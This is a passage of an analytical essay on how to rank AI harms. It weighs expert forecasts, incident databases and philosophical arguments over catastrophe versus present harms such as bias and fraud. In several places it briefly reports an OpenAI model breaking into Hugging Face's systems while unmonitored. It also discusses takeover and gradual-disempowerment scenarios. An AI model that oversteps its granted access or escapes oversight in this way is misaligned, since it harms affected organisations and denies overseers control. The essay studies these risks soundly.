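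Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes expert knowledge, but they acknowledge that good forecasters may give more accurate probabilities. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with strong forecasting records did. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the probability of a catastrophe by 2030. However, one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, so its lower figures do not show that the Delphi panel was wrong.

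The researchers also say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is weak support, because by that standard a forecast of 2% would agree with the panel's 20%.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The study cites guidelines from two US agencies, one of them on dam safety. Engineers can check estimates for a dam against many past failures, which is impossible for most of the AI risks in the study. But the case for precaution does not depend on the panel being exactly right, because even if its figure for dangerous capabilities were ten times too high, the chance of catastrophe in five years would still be 2%. In his interview with Burnham, Slattery more modestly describes the results as what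 experts think deserves attention now, not as a prediction.

The panel gave its last answers in November 2025, before OpenAI's model reached Hugging Face's systems and before the company rated Astra Critical. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the survey to see how opinions change as AI develops.

Incident databases avoid forecasting because they record harms that people have already reported. Vei and colleagues used a public collection of AI incidents and controversies in which annotators had labelled the kinds of harm. Their index uses a version of the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, to measure how concentrated each harm's cases are across ordered levels of severity. It needs only the order of the levels. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the researchers recommend dealing with them first. They report that the ranking stayed stable when they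 changed the order of severity or added errors to the labels. The index does not measure total damage or how many people each harm affected.

A database can also rank only the harms that people notice and report. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which scores the severity of each case, covers over 1,400 incidents, according to MIT Sloan. The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025. Applicants who never learn that a biased model rejected them are unlikely to appear in either count, and neither source can include a catastrophe that has not happened.

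## The argument over whether present harms or possible catastrophes come first

Two people could accept every figure from the panel of 272 experts and still disagree about which harm to address first. If they had only one small safety team, one might assign it to prevent an epidemic because it could kill millions, and the other might assign it to repair a biased hiring tool because applicants are losing jobs now. The EU's drafters made such a choice when they kept weapons on their list of mandatory risks and removed large-scale discrimination.

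### Catastrophe first, because it is vast and irreversible

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for putting catastrophe first. His main concern is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he estimated that Earth could support at least 10^16 more human lives. If each counts as much as a life today, lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 10^16 × 10^-8, or 100 million lives.

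People can fear extinction without relying on such figures. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers also called for action on harms that people already suffer, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They wanted extinction risk to be among the world's top priorities, but did not ask for it to take precedence over discrimination or fraud.

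In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) explain why irreversibility matters separately from size. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population. Humanity can eventually recover from such a disaster and learn from it, but extinction would leave nobody to do so.

Suppose a government can pay for only one of two programmes. One is certain to save 1,000 lives, and the other lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the second programme saves 800 lives on average, so the first is better. If the future lives Bostrom estimates count too, the second saves a billion on average. The choice depends on how much people who do not yet exist should count, and on whether anyone could know that a programme had changed the odds by so little.

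In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead accepts that the case for making existential risk the top global priority depends on adding up all value, including that of future lives, and on treating a small chance of a huge gain as worth its expected value. If we relax these assumptions enough, other priorities, such as health in poor countries, become more pressing.

The argument from extinction also does little to justify the thresholds in most laws and company policies. Humanity would recover from an incident that killed 51 people or cost $200 billion, so California and OpenAI need other reasons for treating such events differently.

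### Present harms first, because they are certain and fall on people with little power

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied three days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.

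They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they objected that it focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored exploited workers, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants who face automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

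Besides pointing to the certainty of present harms, they argue that talk of powerful minds shifts responsibility from the companies that build AI to the systems themselves. They want the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products do. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

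*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) makes a related complaint on behalf of poorer countries. It questions why existential risk, a fear voiced mostly by wealthy parties in the global North, should rank as the most important risk. It gives misinformation in Kenya as an example of a harm that began before large language models.

Certainty alone is a poor reason to put a harm first. Suppose a hiring model will certainly deny 1,000 applicants a job by mistake, and a flaw in hospital software has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 patients. The expected 100 deaths are surely more urgent. The applicants' lack of power matters in a different way. They may never learn of the error, while the hospital has its own reasons to repair the flaw, so outside rules may be more necessary for the hiring model. But the victims of a catastrophe might have no more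 power than the applicants, so lack of power is not always a reason to put present harms first.

The word "imaginary" has also been harder to defend since OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's systems. But the incident supports what Gebru and colleagues wrote about responsibility, because OpenAI had left the model unmonitored.

### Present harms can build up into a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the usual division between social harms and existential risks leaves out how social harms can lead to existential ones. Kasirzadeh distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, caused by one abrupt event such as a superintelligent system taking control, from an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it cannot recover from a further shock.

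She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals control networks of insecure household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A stronger society might have recovered from the blackout. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had already argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that present AI harms could make other existential risks worse.

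*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to permanent loss of control that involves no attack. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does most of the work, people lose their wages and the power to strike. A state funded by taxes on AI profits then has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and culture. People might stay comfortable for a long time, which would hide their loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

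Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what technology does to them, organise and fight back, and any of these responses could slow or reverse the decline.

The Dutch benefits scandal gives each side some support. The parliamentary inquiry, the government's resignation and the redress are the kind of resistance that Jedlička finds missing. But they came too late for many families, and they depended on voters and institutions whose influence Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken.

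If harms can accumulate in this way, some of them, such as the loss of public trust, are more severe than their immediate damage suggests. But this reasoning gives no extra weight to suffering that has no wider effects. A teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot is a grave harm even if it does nothing to destabilise society.

### AI as a normal technology that calls for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a fourth position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it. If so, harms such as entrenched discrimination, mass job losses and a weakened press matter far more than catastrophes. They attribute these harms to people and organisations using AI for their own ends, and consider the harms extremely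 serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

Their remedy is resilience, the ability of a society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Phishing (emails that trick people into giving away passwords or money) shows why this approach is appealing. A model asked for a persuasive email has no way to determine whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it, so refusing obstructs honest users and complying may help criminals. An email filter or a browser warning can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message.

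Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing about systems that act against their developers' wishes. They argue that organisations will give AI important powers only after it has behaved well in less critical work. But nobody had given OpenAI's model access to Hugging Face's systems.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning its goals with their own. *AI is not normal technology* calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk and argues that events have overtaken or will soon overtake some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion. The contest in which AI models moved opinions more than elite debaters did partly supports this criticism.

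Kapoor and Narayanan defended their position against the writer Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). Thompson accepted their account of the labour market but thought that cyber and biological dangers justified extraordinary government action. They replied that restrictions gain only a few months before similar models become widely available. But they agreed that AI might again give attackers the advantage, that hospitals and power grids face real risk, and that limiting access to advanced models might help for a short time. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra when it gave a small group of testers early access to advanced hacking abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan also admitted that resilience needs competent, coordinated government, which the United States often lacks.

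None of this is an argument against regulating present harms. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, points out that the case for treating AI as normal does not apply to laws on the misinformation or deepfakes that AI already produces.

### Whether many small harms can outweigh one large one

The expected-loss rule adds all losses together, so enough small ones always outweigh a large one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of addition. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines a man, Jones, who is stuck under equipment at a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him immediately would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

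Alastair Norcross, in *Comparing Harms* (1997), argues that enough headaches could be worse than one death. He points out that we already accept such trade-offs. A lower speed limit would save lives, but most people think the convenience of millions of drivers justifies a higher one. He also argues that one death seems less bad than a huge number of slightly lesser injuries, each of those injuries seems less bad than a huge number of slightly milder ones, and so on down to headaches. Anyone who rejects his conclusion has to reject one of these comparisons or deny that they can be chained together.

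Alex Voorhoeve defends a compromise called limited aggregation in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). On this view, smaller harms count against a larger one only if they are serious enough relative to it. Roughly, a smaller harm is serious enough if a person could permissibly spare herself that harm instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. For example, you may be permitted to save your own legs instead of a stranger's life, but not to spare yourself a headache. On this view, enough people losing their legs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

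Suppose an automated scam takes $50 from each of a million people, causing each no more than annoyance, and an AI-assisted attack kills one person. By Norcross's reasoning, the scam could be worse if it had enough victims, but not by Scanlon's or Voorhoeve's. If thousands of the victims lost their homes, Voorhoeve's test might allow weighing those losses against the death.

Refusing to add up small harms does not always favour catastrophes over present harms. A banking failure that took $1,000 from each of a million accounts would reach California's financial threshold, but most of the individual losses would be modest. On Scanlon's view, they might not outweigh the harm to a single Dutch child whom the state wrongly took from her parents. Extinction would be different because billions of people would each suffer the gravest harm.

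Uncertain harms are harder for Scanlon's approach to handle. Suppose that a model's release gives each of 8 billion people an extra one-in-ten-million chance of dying. Each person's complaint about this risk is tiny, perhaps weaker than the complaint of someone who loses a job because the release is delayed. But we should expect about 800 people to die, and each of them would have a much stronger complaint than the worker. Whether the release is acceptable may depend on whether we compare the complaints before or after we know who dies.

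### Acting on probabilities that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound probability of an AI catastrophe for an expected-loss calculation. Insurers can count past car accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor an exact model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

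Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if research might show that its true probability is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled out an impact. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same category, but not nuclear war, because its uncertainty comes from unpredictable future events.

A speculative risk can justify precautions. It would have been foolish to ignore the asteroid YR4 before the later measurements. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) criticises a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Its title suggests that a larger possible disaster needs less evidence to deserve attention. But without some minimum probability, anyone could claim priority for a danger by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome.

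Suppose one expert puts the probability of an attack that would kill a million people at 0.1%, and another puts it at 10%. The expected deaths are 1,000 and 100,000. If a ban on a model would prevent the attack but cause 10,000 deaths by delaying medical research, the experts should disagree about the ban. They can still agree on repairing hospital software, which also protects patients from ordinary criminals.

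Because experts disagree, there is a case for measures that help whichever of them is right. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as examples. But they accept that other policies require choosing between the experts' views. For example, making powerful models widely available prevents a few companies from controlling them, but could be disastrous if the models can escape human control.

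### How much irreversibility should count

Irreversibility supports more than one side of the argument. Extinction is irreversible for everyone, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that a gradual loss of human influence could be too. A death or a childhood spent in care is irreversible for one person. But an economy may fully recover from a $100 billion outage, so some events that count as catastrophes in the Delphi study are more reversible than harms to a single family.

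Irreversibility is most useful for deciding what to do first. Suppose a company has a biased hiring model and a poorly protected hacking model, and the expected loss from each this year is the same. The company can withdraw the hiring model next month and compensate many of the applicants. It cannot recall the hacking model once thieves have copied it, so it should secure that model first, though the applicants still have a claim to redress afterwards.

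### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Warnings about one kind of harm might distract people from the other, even if both deserve attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, registering their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

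Each participant read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would not differ between groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much impact these would have.

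The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings compared with the control group. Capability is rated from 1 to 5, and everything else from 1 to 10. A dash means the article gives no figure.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
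| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

"Not significant" means that chance could easily explain the difference, after adjusting for the large number of hypotheses. Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 fits the idea of distraction, and its adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The larger third study did not replicate it. The published figures for that study imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 points, which is compatible with a small fall but not with one as large as in Study 2.

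Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they tested campaign messages. They report that extinction warnings have not produced sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

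These results are good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make people care less about bias or misinformation, but they cannot show what years of such coverage would do. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could give high scores to all of them, whereas a legislature with limited time or a company with a fixed safety budget has to choose. Hoes drew a suitably modest conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present problems.

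In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the distraction argument into four claims about institutions: talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies direct attention to the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not yet exist. They found these claims largely unsupported. In 2024, for example, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer.

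The evidence since then is mixed. Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk in 2025, and the EU's drafters stopped requiring every developer to assess discrimination. But Narayanan and Kapoor count 700 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2024 alone, and most state AI laws and bills concern present harms such as bias. Neither the number of bills nor the veto shows what lawmakers would have done if nobody had warned them about extinction.

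*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the debate's effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. Britain's House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears of human extinction must not distract policymakers.

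Company priorities are even harder to judge from outside. xAI's safety policy did not cover the sexualised images that Grok was making, and a focus on catastrophes may have distracted the company from this harm. But Grok's safety team was reportedly so small that it might have missed the problem whatever the policy covered. A breakdown of a company's staff and spending by type of harm, before and after it adopted its catastrophe policy, would be much better evidence of distraction than a survey of the public.
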